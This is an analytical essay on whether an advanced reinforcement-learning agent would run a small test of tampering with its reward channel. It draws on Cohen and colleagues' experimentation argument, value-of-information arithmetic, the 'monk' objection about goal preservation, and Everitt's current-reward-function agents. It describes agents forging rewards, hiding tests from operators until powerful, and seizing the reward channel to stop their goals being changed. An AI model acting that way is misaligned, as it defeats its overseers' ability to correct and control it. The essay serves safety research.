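# Would an advanced agent refuse to test whether tampering with its reward pays?

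## The argument that an advanced agent would test its reward channel

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns how to act from a numerical score of its results, called its reward. At each step the agent receives an observation and a reward, then chooses an action. Its policy is the rule, often a neural network, that turns its observations into actions. The aim is to collect as much reward as possible over some number of future steps, called the agent's horizon. If the horizon is one step, only the next reward counts, but over a million steps it can make sense to give up reward now for more later.

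Programs trained this way have beaten people at chess and Go, and developers use the same method to make chatbots give answers that people rate highly. Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter trace the underlying problem to 1933 in *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback* (The Conversation). That year, the pathologist William Thompson asked how a doctor should assign two untested treatments to a series of patients to cure as many as possible. A doctor who always gives the treatment that looks better so far may never discover that the other one works better, but testing for too long means giving the worse treatment to patients the better one could have cured.

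Reward reaches an agent through a physical path called the reward channel. A person types in a rating, or a program computes a score from sensor readings, and the number travels along a wire to a memory cell, where the training procedure or the agent's planner reads it. The theory of reinforcement learning places this channel outside the world the agent can affect. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that this is false for a general-purpose agent, because the computer that stores the number is part of the agent's surroundings. The agent might therefore engage in reward tampering, which means interfering with the channel, or with the rule that computes the reward, so that the number no longer tracks what its designers intended. The paper compares this to raising a grizzly bear, which can be taught tricks with fish as a cub but can take the fish from its trainer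 as an adult.

A software agent has to work out what its reward depends on. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argued that an advanced agent would find out by experiment. According to this experimentation argument, the agent would run a tampering test, a small and deliberate act of tampering done to learn what reward depends on. After seeing the result, it would take permanent control of the reward channel.

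### The box and the camera

Cohen and his co-authors explain the argument using an imaginary box that displays a number between 0 and 1. The display always accurately shows how good the world is as a fraction of how good it could be. An operator points a camera at the display, software reads the digits from the picture, and the agent receives the result as its reward. The agent has to learn how its actions change the number and choose the ones that raise it.

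The box is magic so that its reward can't be badly chosen. Much of the worry about reinforcement learning concerns badly chosen rewards, as with a program that played a boat-racing game by collecting bonus items instead of finishing the race. In a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen resists calling the problem with the box "specification gaming", because the name suggests that more careful specification would fix it. The box's specification is already perfect, so any failure would arise because the number still has to get from the box to the agent.

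Instead of giving the agent a numerical reward, an operator could try telling it to make the world better. In the interview, Cohen says this only adds a string of text to the program's actions and observations. He has seen no convincing way to turn that text into a procedure that picks actions as the text intends, though he does not call it impossible. His answer is somewhat dated, since language models do follow written instructions. But developers train them to do so partly with reward, so training still involves a reward channel.

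After the agent has acted for a while, every reward it has received has equalled both the number on the box and the number the camera recorded. Cohen calls the hypothesis that reward depends on the box the distal model, because the box is far from the agent's own computation. The proximal model is the hypothesis that reward depends on the signal that arrives, whatever caused it. (It stands for a whole family of models, since reward might equally depend on the number in the wire or in the memory cell.) As long as nothing comes between the box and the camera, the two models are observationally equivalent. They predict exactly the same data, so more rewards of the same kind would not help the agent tell them apart.

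The operator also can't easily rule out the proximal model by demonstration. The podcast's hosts suggested holding false numbers in front of the camera during training and marking those rewards as mistakes, perhaps by pressing a button. Cohen replied that a slightly amended proximal model, in which reward is what the camera sees so long as nobody is pressing the button, would still fit the whole record. The amended model is a little more complicated than the original. Cohen allowed that enough such complications might lead an agent to disregard the proximal model altogether, and said he would like someone to find out whether they would.

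The agent can tell the models apart more quickly by holding a sheet of paper with a different number on it in front of the camera. Suppose the box displays 0.6 and the paper has a 1 on it. A reward of 0.6 would show that the proximal model is wrong, and a reward of 1 would show that the distal model is wrong. Because of how the operator has set up the system, the reward will be 1. From then on, the agent plans to raise the number in front of the camera, and it cares about the state of the world only so far as it affects the camera. *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, a summary for the public from the University of Oxford, gives a more everyday example, in which an agent gets reward when its camera detects a smiling person and tries gluing a printed photograph of one over the lens.

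The agent is not mistaken here, because the proximal model correctly describes the hardware. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* treats tampering as the correct generalisation from past rewards for an agent that maximises them. It adds that an agent which understands computers might reach this conclusion by reasoning, even if it had no chance to tamper during training. The evidence is also one-sided, because an agent can make the reward differ from the number on the box but can never receive a reward that differs from the signal it receives. Cohen and colleagues therefore write that "no observation can refute" the hypothesis that sending the reward was itself what satisfied us.

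### The assumptions

The argument concerns an agent in an unknown environment. A Go program has the rules of Go built in and only needs to plan, but nobody can supply the code for the real world, so an agent acting there has to learn how it works, including how rewards work. The argument rests on six assumptions, four of which lead to the conclusion that the agent would test its reward channel.

Assumption 1 is that a sufficiently advanced agent will generate hypotheses about its unknown environment at least as well as a human does. The environment includes whatever produces the reward, so the agent will have hypotheses about that too. People can think of the proximal model, so the agent will also think of it. Cohen has said he regrets leaving this last step implicit. His main defence of the assumption is the example of a player who is dropped into one new video game after another and has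 to work out what scores points.

Assumption 2 is that an advanced agent planning under uncertainty probably understands the costs and benefits of learning, and probably acts rationally on that understanding. This gives the agent a motive to test its reward channel. The value of information is how much better an agent expects to do by learning something before it acts. This value can be zero. Cohen's example in the interview is an agent that finds one hypothesis a billion times likelier than its rival and cares only about its next five rewards, so it should not bother to check. He lists the point as an assumption because he has designed an agent that violates it. That agent judges each plan by the worst outcome that any reasonably plausible model predicts, so it tends to avoid whatever it has never tried.

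Assumption 3 is that an advanced agent is unlikely to have a large inductive bias against the proximal model and in favour of the distal one. An agent's inductive bias, or prior, is how plausible it finds a hypothesis before seeing the evidence. The assumption requires only that the agent not dismiss the proximal model; the agent need not favour it. Cohen grants that the assumption holds for only some agents, and he expects it to fail for a program that has only ever played chess. But he thinks an agent that has to model offices, cameras and computers anyway needs almost nothing extra to represent the proximal model.

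Assumption 4 is that the agent can run experiments to tell the two models apart, and that both models predict it would give up little reward by doing so. Both must predict this because the agent does not yet know which model is true. Cohen argues that anyone who thinks testing would sacrifice too much reward must show that a brilliant agent could find no test that avoids this, and he doubts that human operators could block every such test.

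Assumption 5 is that an agent with a rich enough set of actions can probably achieve anything that no conceivable theoretical argument rules out. Assumption 6 is that a sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a weaker one at any game that can be won. These two assumptions extend the argument from an agent that tampers with its reward using a sheet of paper to a catastrophe in which the agent spends all the energy it can seize on protecting its camera from comets and people.

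### How likely Cohen thinks the assumptions are to fail

Later in 2022, in an entry for a prize competition on the risks of AI, Cohen assigned probabilities to the assumptions. He was arguing that the chance of catastrophe exceeds 35 per cent, so he chose figures that lean towards the assumptions failing, and therefore towards survival. He was willing to defend these concessions against someone more optimistic, but warned that his real credences might be very different and might not even rank the assumptions in the same order.

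Cohen imagined a future in which at least ten groups run extremely advanced long-term agents without trying to avoid his assumptions. The figures estimate the share of those agents for which a given assumption would fail, not the chance that the assumption is false.

| Assumption | Fails for at least this share of the agents | Cohen's optimistic credence |
|---|---|---|
| 1, human-level hypotheses | 5% | 10% |
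| 2, rational learning | 40% / 80% / 90% | 40% / 10% / 5% |
| 3, no large bias against the proximal model | 35% / 75% / 90% | 25% / 10% / 3% |
| 4, a cheap test exists | 30% / 70% / 90% | 30% / 10% / 3% |

He gave a 25 per cent chance that assumption 3 fails for at least 35 per cent of such agents, and a 3 per cent chance that it fails for 90 per cent of them. He gave a 10 per cent chance that every such agent violates at least one of the assumptions.

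These numbers suit Cohen's purpose better than the question of whether a particular agent would refuse the test. If one agent in a large population is enough for disaster, a safeguard that works for a third of them does little to prevent it, so Cohen can be generous about partial failures. For a single agent drawn from that population, the figures for assumption 3, taken at face value, are compatible with a 13 to 47 per cent chance of a large bias against the proximal model. That leaves considerable room for refusal by Cohen's own estimates, though he made them deliberately generous.

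### When the test pays

A numerical example makes "large bias" and "small cost" precise. Suppose honest work yields a reward of 0.6 per step under either model, since both fit everything the agent has seen. Tampering yields 1 per step if the proximal model is true and 0 if it is false, so a single step of tampering shows the agent whether that model is true. Let p be the probability the agent assigns to the proximal model, and T its horizon in steps.

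If the proximal model is true, an agent that tests at once and then keeps tampering collects T, where honest work would have brought 0.6T. It gains 0.4T. If the proximal model is false, the agent loses one step's honest pay, 0.6, and goes back to work. The test is worth running when the expected gain exceeds the expected loss:

p × 0.4T > (1 − p) × 0.6

Rearranged, this gives

p > 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4T)

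For a horizon of 1000 steps, the threshold is about 0.0015. The agent risks 0.6 for a chance at 400, so it should run the test even if it thinks the proximal model is very probably false. If anything, the example overstates what the agent gives up by testing, since holding a sheet of paper in front of a camera need not take up a whole step's work.

The same condition in terms of odds shows how far assumption 3 depends on the horizon. The agent leaves the test alone only if it finds the distal model at least 2T/3 times as likely as the proximal one. For 1000 steps that means odds of about 667 to 1. Cohen's billion to one, which settles the matter for an agent with five rewards to come, stops settling it at a horizon of 1.5 billion steps, or roughly 48 years at a step a second. No bias is large in itself. It is large or small next to the time the agent has left to profit from the answer. (Many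 systems have no sharp cut-off and instead multiply each later reward by a further discount factor γ, a little below 1. The formula still holds, with 1/(1 − γ) in place of T, so a γ of 0.999 corresponds to 1000 steps.)

The calculation leaves out the chance that, whichever model is true, the operators notice the test and switch the agent off straight after it. At a horizon of 1000 steps, a one per cent chance of this raises the threshold from 0.0015 to about 0.017. A ten per cent chance raises it to 0.17, and at forty per cent the test is not worth running unless the agent is already all but certain of the result. A longer horizon helps little, because an agent with more future to exploit also has more to lose. Assumption 4 therefore requires more than its modest wording suggests, because the test must go unnoticed as well as sacrifice little reward. Cohen accepts that an agent caught tampering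 before it is powerful would be shut down, and concludes that a clever one would do nothing noticeable until it is powerful. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* likewise predicts that the agent would hide its intentions and wait. An agent with a long horizon has time to wait for an unobserved moment, but whether it would get one depends on its operators as much as on its intelligence.

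A designer can also use the agent's prior to make the test less attractive. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, describe an agent whose real rewards lie between 0 and 1 but whose prior allows for rewards as low as some large negative number. After a long run of good rewards, it has little to gain from trying anything new and, as far as it can tell, a lot to lose. It leaves exploration to trusted mentors, human or artificial, and hands control to a mentor whenever its own expected reward falls below a set level. In the example above, if a failed test brought −1000 for its one step instead of 0, the threshold at 1000 steps would rise from 0.0015 to 0.71. Cohen had earlier listed pessimistic agents as exceptions to assumption 2. But this agent weighs gains and losses in the ordinary Bayesian way at nearly every step, so it seems more natural to say that it violates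 assumption 4, because its prior gives it reason to expect large losses from new actions.

Assumption 4 fails more simply when rewards stop arriving after training. The agent then can't learn anything from experiments, so it has to act on its current value of p. In the example, it would tamper only if p were above 0.6, however long its horizon. Cohen expects that a capable agent in this position would hedge by putting a 1 in front of the camera and also working to raise the number on the box.

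### Short horizons

With T = 5, the possible gain shrinks to 2 while the possible loss is still 0.6, so the threshold rises to about 0.23. An agent that gives the proximal model a probability of 0.1 would run the test with a horizon of 14 steps or more and decline it with 13. At T = 1, the threshold is 0.6 and the information has no value because no steps are left in which to use it. A test that takes several steps to prepare is even worse for a short-horizon agent. Short horizons therefore block the argument even when the agent understands both models and is rational about learning, because the expected gain from the test is smaller than the expected loss.

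Cohen regards limiting the agent to short-term reward as one of the more promising ways around the problem, though he is somewhat uneasy about how far to extend the limit. An agent that counts only the next hour of reward could hardly take over the world in that time, but it might break the clock that ends the hour. He thinks the safe length depends on how long breaking the clock would take. Such an agent can still learn from every earlier episode, because how far back it learns and how far ahead it counts reward are separate choices.

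A short horizon removes the agent's reason to experiment, but it does not prevent tampering whose payoff the agent already knows. Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, prove that if the agent can always take an action that is certain to secure the maximum reward, and honest work always earns less reward, then the optimal policy takes that action at every discount factor, including zero, where only the next reward counts. Their example is a language model that grades its own answers and receives the grade as its reward. In the formula, this is the case p = 1, which exceeds the threshold at every horizon. *MONA* (2025), which proposes training agents on short horizons, accepts much the same limit. It replaces the problem of multi-step tampering with that of one-step tampering, which is easier to deal with. To keep the agent useful, it adds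 to each immediate reward an overseer's estimate of how much the action has improved later prospects, so that more of the foresight comes from the overseer and less from the optimisation.

Many developers will want agents that plan far ahead on their own, and the threshold stays low for those agents. *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) extends the worry from reinforcement learning to long-term planning agents in general, and proposes that developers should not be permitted to build sufficiently capable ones.

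### Where the replies strike

Even if the horizon is long and the agent can test its reward channel privately, using few resources, it might still refuse. Three parts of the calculation could lead it to do so.

The argument measures every payoff in reward. An agent with a distal goal, meaning a goal it already holds about the world, has no reason to count a 1 on a sheet of paper as a gain. It may even see the test as a danger if the result would change what it later pursues. This objection is only to the assumption that the agent values reward, so it is compatible with the agent weighing gains and losses faultlessly.

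The value of p can also be disputed. An agent that cares only about maximising reward can still work honestly for its whole life, without ever testing whether tampering pays, if its design or training has given it a strong enough prior for the distal model. This objection denies assumption 3, and it requires the prior to favour the distal model by odds of 2T/3 to 1.

The agent may also have no p. The calculation assumes an agent that represents both models and weighs them, but training may produce a policy that acts well without containing either. Such an agent does not refuse the test, because it never considers it. The dispute here is over assumption 1, and over whether an agent could become very capable without ever considering where its reward comes from.

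## A monk who refuses a drug: declining a test that would change one's goal

A commenter on Cohen's 2022 prize essay accepted assumption 1, about forming hypotheses, but denied that having a hypothesis gives an agent a reason to test it. A monk may suspect that narcotics would feel more rewarding than any meditation he has experienced, yet refuse them because he sees that they would turn him towards the drug and away from what he cares about now, such as seeing other people smile. Likewise, an agent that wants a high number on the box could understand the camera perfectly and never hold the sheet of paper up to it.

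Applied to the agent, the reply needs five premises:

1. The agent already has a distal goal. It ranks its plans by what they do to the number on the box.
2. A tampering test might change the agent, so that afterwards it ranks plans by the signal.
3. The agent foresees this.
4. The agent judges every plan by the goal it has now, including plans that would change that goal.
5. By its present goal, the risk of coming to pursue the signal outweighs anything useful the test could teach it.

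If all five are true, the agent declines the test.

Premise 2 needs a mechanism, since reading a number doesn't ordinarily change what anyone wants. *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, an essay on how reinforcement learners come to want things, supplies one. It divides the learner into a planner with desires and a simple rule that edits them. Whenever the reward differs from how strongly the planner desired what just happened, the rule changes how desirable the planner finds whatever it had in mind at the time. Someone who has liked sweets since childhood may later learn that certain signals in the brain predict the same reward. They don't start to crave the signals, because their liking for sweets already predicts the reward, so the rule has nothing to correct.

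If the planner placed little value on the paper, then holds it up and receives a 1, the rule has a large error to correct, and the correction makes the paper more attractive. An agent that learns in roughly this way can safely think about the proximal model but can't safely test it. Premise 2 is false for an agent whose goal can't be changed by experience. Such an agent need not fear the test, though if its goal is purely distal, it has nothing to gain from it either.

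Premise 4 leads to goal preservation, which means acting so that one's future self keeps one's present goals. People do this selectively. In the essay's example, someone who prefers chocolate ice cream may not mind coming to prefer strawberry, but would mind very much if changes in the brain gradually ended their love for their children. An agent could care as little about keeping its goal for the box as most people care about keeping their taste in ice cream. But if it plans to keep the number high for a long time, it will usually need its future self to still want that.

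### Whether motives matter

Cohen replied that his argument doesn't depend on what an agent wants for its own sake. He described a program that plays video games, uses its reward to refine its idea of success, and then pursues success. Cohen argued that this program is deliberately optimising reward, whatever its ultimate reason, and still satisfies assumptions 1 to 4. He compared this with predicting what would happen if Edward Snowden, who leaked secret US intelligence files, tried to enter the White House. Guards would probably catch him and he would go to jail, and we can predict that without knowing his deeper reasons.

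The prediction assumes that Snowden tries to get in. His reasons would matter a great deal in predicting whether he tries, and the commenter disputes whether the agent would try. An agent that collects reward for some further reason will look like any other reward maximiser as long as honest work is the only way to collect it, but its reasons start to matter once it could get the reward by tampering. Another comment in the thread gives the example of someone playing a video game for a high score, who doesn't want to get it by cheating. The player behaves like a reward maximiser only if "reward" means the score they would have had without cheating.

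Cohen's answer is stronger when the agent wants reward for a further purpose that any reward would serve, whether forged or honest. Suppose an agent wants high scores because its developers keep running the programs that score well, and it needs to keep running to finish its own project. A forged 1 is as useful to it as an honest one, provided nobody notices. This agent has a goal about the world and doesn't want reward for its own sake, yet it has a good reason to run the test. The monk's reply therefore works only if the agent has a distal goal that tampering would set back, such as one about the number on the box.

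In the experimentation argument, Cohen's agent learns from its reward what to pursue, so a surprising reward can change its goal. The commenter replied that a competent agent keeps its goals fixed and uses its observations to find better ways to achieve them. A monk who wants people to smile might discover that a joke works better than a sermon and change his sermons, but he doesn't use his own pleasure to learn whether he should want people to smile.

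Cohen and the commenter are each right about the agent they have in mind. Cohen's agent has hypotheses about what its goal is, while the commenter's agent has a goal. Training might well produce an agent in between that partly holds a distal goal. Whether it would refuse the test depends on what it means to partly hold a goal.

### What it means to hold a goal in part

The claim that an agent's goal is 70 per cent the box and 30 per cent the signal could describe a credence, meaning that the agent has one goal and is 70 per cent sure that goal is the number on the box. It could also describe a fixed weight. The agent would then know that it cares about both, and the box would count for 0.7 of its utility, the number that measures how much it wants an outcome. Or the figure could be a rough average of how strongly two separate drives influence the agent, with the balance shifting between situations.

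The fixed weight is the easiest to work out. Let w be the weight on the distal goal and 1 − w the weight on the signal. A step of honest work scores 0.6 on both. A step of tampering scores 0 on the distal goal, because the agent neglects its work, and 1 on the signal. The utilities are then

honest work: w × 0.6 + (1 − w) × 0.6 = 0.6

tampering: w × 0 + (1 − w) × 1 = 1 − w

The agent prefers tampering only if 1 − w is more than 0.6, or w is below 0.4. At w = 0.7, tampering is worth 0.3 a step, half as much as honest work.

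An agent with a credence of 0.7 that its goal is the box arrives at the same two values, 0.6 and 0.3. The two agents' choices are indistinguishable as long as neither can learn anything, but they respond differently to the chance to run a test.

For the agent with the credence, p is 0.3, far above the threshold of about 0.0015 for a horizon of 1000 steps. If it tests, there is a 30 per cent chance that it discovers the signal was its goal all along and collects 1000, and a 70 per cent chance that it loses one step of honest work and collects 599.4. The average is about 720, against 600 for honest work. The monk's reply fails here because the agent sees the result as a discovery about what its goal already was, rather than a corruption of that goal.

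(This assumes that the agent treats the reward from the test as evidence about its goal, as the agent in the experimentation argument does. If it were unsure what its operator had meant by the rewards, a 1 that it had produced with its own sheet of paper would tell it nothing.)

For the agent with the fixed weight, tampering is worth 0.3 a step and honest work 0.6, whatever the test shows. If the test can't change its goal, the agent loses 0.3 on the step it spends testing and gains nothing. If there is a 50 per cent chance that the test leaves it tampering permanently, it also expects to lose 0.15 on each of the remaining 999 steps, for a total expected loss of about 150. The changed agent might place a high value on its stream of 1s, but the agent deciding whether to test values each of those steps at 0.3.

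| Agent | Honest work throughout | Tampering throughout | Testing first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% sure that its goal is the box | 600 | 300 | about 720 |
| Weight 0.7 on the box, goal can't change | 600 | 300 | 599.7 |
| Weight 0.7 on the box, 50% chance of tampering for good | 600 | 300 | about 450 |

A longer horizon makes the agent with the credence more inclined to test and the agent with the weight less inclined. The credence needed to stop the test rises with the horizon, but the critical weight stays at a modest 0.4.

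The critical weight does depend on how well honest work scores. If it scores h on both counts, the agent prefers tampering whenever w is below 1 − h. At h = 0.2, an agent with w = 0.7 would rather tamper, and it can work this out without a test. A weight high enough to keep an agent honest when its work goes well may therefore be too low when the work goes badly.

The example also assumes that tampering interferes with the agent's work. If the agent could tape the paper over the lens and carry on working, each step would score 0.6 on the distal goal and 1 on the signal, which is worth 0.72 at w = 0.7. Any weight on the signal, however small, would then make the tape attractive, and only the risk of a changed goal could deter the agent. If the tape had a 50 per cent chance of making the agent care only about the signal, and so stop working, the average would fall to 0.51 a step and the agent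 would leave the lens alone. It would accept the risk if the chance were below about 29 per cent.

So the agent's choice can depend on the size of this chance, and the 50 per cent is only an illustration. Human drug use suggests the true figure could be much lower. *Addiction, Cognition, and the Visceral Brain*, a paper on the economics of drug use, notes that a sizable fraction of the population experiments with drugs but only a small fraction becomes addicted. An artificial agent might be easier or harder to change than a person, depending on how strongly its training responds to a single surprising reward.

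### Good's theorem and where it stops

A theorem by the statistician I. J. Good supports Assumption 2, about learning rationally. In 1967, Good proved that a rational agent never expects to do worse by making a free observation before it chooses. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces the proof to a question from the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who asked why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence to one based on less, if each correctly reflects its own evidence. Good answered that more evidence leads to better decisions on average. Frank Ramsey had already proved much the same thing in an unpublished note, and Janina Hosiasson published a related argument in 1931.

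The proof compares two quantities. Let e stand for a possible result of the observation, P(e) for its probability, and U(a, e) for the expected utility of act a given that result. An agent that chooses now has to pick one act to cover every result, so the best it can expect is

max over a of [ sum over e of P(e) × U(a, e) ]

An agent that looks first can pick the best act for each result, and expects

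sum over e of [ P(e) × max over a of U(a, e) ]

For each result, the act chosen after looking is at least as good as the single act chosen in advance. So choosing after looking is at least as good on average, and it is better if different results call for different acts.

Neth's *Rational Aversion to Information* describes a race between two horses. A bet on either horse pays $1 if that horse wins and loses $2 otherwise. The horses are equally likely to win, so the best choice is not to bet. But one horse has a three in four chance of winning in the rain, and the other has the same chance in sunshine. Someone who hears an accurate forecast before betting can back the horse favored by the weather and expect to make 25 cents.

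*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) uses similar reasoning to argue that gathering information is a convergent instrumental goal, one that helps with almost any final goal. Free information never takes an option away, because the agent can always act as if it had learned nothing.

The monk can't count on acting as if he had learned nothing after he takes the drug. Good's proof uses the same U before and after the observation, so the agent that acts on the result wants the same things as the agent that decided to look. Neth states this assumption and sets aside cases where learning changes the utility function. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, also assumes that the agent's basic desires stay the same. Suppose instead that the test replaces U with a different function V. The later agent picks the act that is best by V, and that act may be worse by U than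 what the agent would have done without looking. With w = 0.7, an agent that comes to care only about the signal will pick tampering, which is worth 1 to it and 0.3 to the agent it used to be. The earlier agent then loses half its utility per step by looking.

Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, identifies a closely related condition, that the agent must be certain its later self will choose the best act in light of the result. His example of someone who fails it is a compulsive loser, who reads the evidence correctly and then picks the worst option. A sober monk could reasonably see his drugged self in much the same way.

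The theorem can also fail when nobody's desires change. Skyrms recalls an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to check that it is dry. Schwarz describes a reader who enjoys suspense and would spoil a crime novel by first finding out who the villain is. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, state the general requirement that looking must not affect anything that the success of the later act depends on. A tampering test that prompts the operators to step in would also break this requirement.

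Doubts about one's own reasoning can have the same effect. Neth shows that an agent can be rationally required to refuse free information if it isn't certain that it will update its beliefs correctly. In the horse race, a bettor who hears the forecast and then backs the wrong horse expects to lose $1.25. If the bettor thinks the chance of making this mistake is more than one in six, it is better not to listen. An agent could therefore refuse a tampering test even if its goal were secure, because it expected the experience to distort its judgement.

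None of this helps the agent with the credence, because learning what one's goal is doesn't change the goal. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, extend Good's result to agents uncertain about their own values. They prove that, under broad conditions, pausing to refine one's values has positive expected utility. They assume that the value an agent now places on an act equals the average value it expects to place on it after reflection, and they distinguish such refinement from experiences that transform a person's preferences.

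Their assumption can be used to check the two agents. The agent with the credence now values a step of tampering at 0.3. After the test, it will value that step at 1 with probability 0.3 and at 0 with probability 0.7, which averages 0.3, as the assumption requires. The agent with the weight also starts at 0.3, but it expects to end up at 1 or stay at 0.3 with equal probability, which averages 0.65. It can predict that the test will, on average, raise its opinion of tampering, so it has a good reason not to trust the opinion it would end up with.

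A possible change of goal can affect the agent's choice only if the agent foresees it. *Strategic Attribute Learning* (2024) models someone whose preferences may change between gathering information and making a decision. A sophisticated agent knows its preferences might change, while a naive one expects them to stay the same. A naive monk would try the drug out of curiosity, confident that he would still judge the experience by a monk's values. An artificial agent could likewise understand cameras well but its own training poorly. It would then hold up the paper even though it had a distal goal to lose.

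### Competing drives

Few people have fixed weights. *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* distinguishes a weak drive for reward (wanting more of it, other things being equal) from a strong one (wanting nothing else). It suggests that nearly all people have only the weak drive, if feeling good is a rough stand-in for reward. It argues that artificial agents will probably be similar, because the rule that edits desires gives credit to many things besides the reward signal. It concludes that a robot with a remote-control reward button might or might not want to grab the remote.

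When an agent has several drives, the monk's reply works if the distal drive controls the agent's conduct whenever it could tamper. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) gives some evidence of how unsteady that control can be. It tested three language models that wrote code under constraints that conflicted with other values. The models readily abandoned constraints that opposed security or privacy, but resisted giving up security and privacy themselves. In an experiment that pulled the models from utility towards privacy, GPT-5 mini went from no violations without pressure to almost complete violation with it. Violations also tended to increase as the models repeatedly met the same arguments. Grok Code Fast 1, which drifted little elsewhere, showed a worrying amount of drift from privacy towards utility. These experiments didn't involve reward tampering, but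 they suggest that a drive that controls an agent's conduct at first may stop doing so under enough pressure.

Even rare lapses become likely over a long horizon. Suppose the agent's weight on the distal goal is usually 0.7, but at each step it has an independent one in a thousand chance of dipping below 0.4. Over 1000 steps, the chance of at least one dip is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63 per cent. If the agent can tamper during a dip, and tampering strengthens its drive for the signal, a single dip may be enough to change the agent permanently.

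An agent that foresees this can take precautions while its distal drive still controls its behaviour. *Addiction, Cognition, and the Visceral Brain* describes drug users who do so by checking into rehabilitation centres or taking disulfiram, which makes later drinking unpleasant. The agent might ask its operators to put a shield around the camera.

It might also take precautions that its operators would not like. The commenter who proposed the monk doubted that there was any real disagreement over whether advanced agents would interfere with their reward, because an agent with a goal to protect would probably want control over whatever process shapes its goals. The essay on desires likewise predicts that, by default, a planner aware of the rule that edits its desires will try to sabotage that rule. An agent like the monk could therefore refuse to forge any reward and still seize the reward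 channel, to stop anyone from using it to change what the agent wants. Cohen and colleagues predicted this kind of intervention in the provision of reward, but for a different motive.

### Whether people are evidence about reinforcement learners

Cohen also doubts that we can learn much from human examples about agents trained by reward. He thinks people can turn down intense pleasure because evolution built many of their goals directly into the brain. He points out that people remember feeling attracted to others before they had any sexual experience that could have rewarded the feeling. He suspects that some instincts even protect us from shortcuts to reward. Someone who is already full could keep chewing food for the taste and spitting it out, but most people find the idea disgusting and, above all, pointless.

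A person with an innate goal doesn't have to infer it from reward, so tampering with reward can't reveal anything about it. But on Cohen's view, an agent that has learned everything from reward has no independent goal for the test to endanger, so premise 1 is false for that agent.

Cohen directed this objection at the people whose theory of human values the commenter was defending. He thought they believed that people learn only by reinforcement, but the commenter answered that he had misread them. In their theory, the brain also learns by predicting sensory input, and its reward system consists of genetically hard-coded circuits in the brainstem and midbrain. The commenter thought that Cohen probably meant these circuits by "innate", and that they underlie at least some of the instincts Cohen listed.

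Both sides therefore accept that genes supply something, but they disagree about whether genes supply goals or only a reward system that helps people acquire goals as they grow up. Cohen's example of attraction is good evidence that genes supply some goals fairly directly, but it doesn't explain the monk very well. Nobody is born wanting to meditate, and monastic vows often forbid what innate drives push people towards. A monk probably acquired during his lifetime most of what allows him to refuse the drug. This counts against the idea that only an inborn goal can withstand the offer of a large reward.

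The monk's refusal doesn't show that reward alone could have given him such a goal. He also had teachers and books, and he may have watched other people become addicted. His case is better evidence about agents that get some of their goals from a source other than reward. Language models may be such agents, since developers first train them to predict human writing and bring in reward later. The human example is much weaker evidence about a program that begins with random settings and learns only from reward, and Cohen's objection is strongest there. But Cohen's explanation of why people resist also suggests a way around the problem. If a person whose goal is written directly into the brain has nothing to discover by tampering with reward, the same should be true of a machine if engineers manage to write a goal into it.

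## Agents designed or trained to judge tampering by their present goal

A reward function is the rule that computes an agent's reward, usually a program that takes in information about the state of the world and returns a number. It runs on a computer, so a capable agent might find a way to edit it. Engineers can, at least in theory, write a goal into a machine. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) specifies agents that would gain nothing by editing their reward function, however capable they became.

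An ordinary reinforcement learner predicts the reward it will receive at each future step and picks the plan with the largest total. If a plan includes changing the reward function, the later rewards come from the changed function, so a change that raises them enough can give that plan the largest total. Under current-reward-function optimization, the agent instead predicts future states of the world and scores them all with its present reward function. Everitt and colleagues trace the idea to the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, who in 2007 may have been the first to encounter the problem, while designing programs that could rewrite any part of their own code.

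### Rocks and diamonds

Their running example is a gridworld, a small board on which the agent moves from square to square. The board holds one diamond, two rocks and a goal area, and the agent can push the pieces around. At each step it receives

reward = d × (diamonds in the goal area) + r × (rocks in the goal area)

The designers want diamonds and no rocks, so d should be +1 and r should be −1. But each value is stored on a square of the board, and its sign flips when the agent steps on that square.

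Suppose both values start out correct and the goal area has room for everything. An agent that delivers only the diamond gets a reward of 1 per step. If it first flips r and then delivers all three pieces, it gets 3 per step, so an ordinary reinforcement learner flips r. A current-reward-function agent scores the same plan with the current values, under which one diamond and two rocks are worth 1 − 2 = −1 per step, so it delivers only the diamond and leaves r unchanged.

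In symbols, the two agents differ by one subscript. Let S_t be the state of the board at step t, θ_t the values of d and r at that step, and R(S_t; θ_t) the resulting reward. At step k, the agents maximise these sums over all later steps t:

ordinary agent: sum of R(S_t; θ_t)

current-reward-function agent: sum of R(S_t; θ_k)

The agent's action at step k cannot change θ_k, because those values were set before it acted. The agent might do better if the current reward function were easier to satisfy, but it cannot make it easier.

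In *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, Everitt, Kumar and Hutter report an experiment on a similar board, where the agent could change the rules by pushing words around. A standard reinforcement learner quickly found that changing the rule and collecting rocks, which outnumbered the diamonds, earned more reward. The current-reward-function agent collected less reward but was much better at gathering diamonds. It had learned separate estimates of how many rocks and diamonds it could deliver, and at each moment it maximised the one selected by the current rule.

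This design needs what Everitt and colleagues call query access, which lets the agent look up the score its reward function would give to any state it imagines. Cohen and colleagues describe an agent without this access. It has to work out from past rewards what reward depends on, which gives it a reason to experiment. The design is therefore not a counterexample to their argument, but it does show that skill at planning doesn't by itself make an agent want to rewrite its reward function.

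### Whether the agent protects its reward function

In the main version of the rocks-and-diamonds game, the reward function at first wrongly rewards rocks and penalises diamonds. A user standing on one of the squares corrects both values if the agent comes by. A current-reward-function agent might therefore push rocks into the goal area for a while, meet the user, and then push them out again to make room for diamonds. How it responds to this possibility depends on whether its plans account for later changes to the function.

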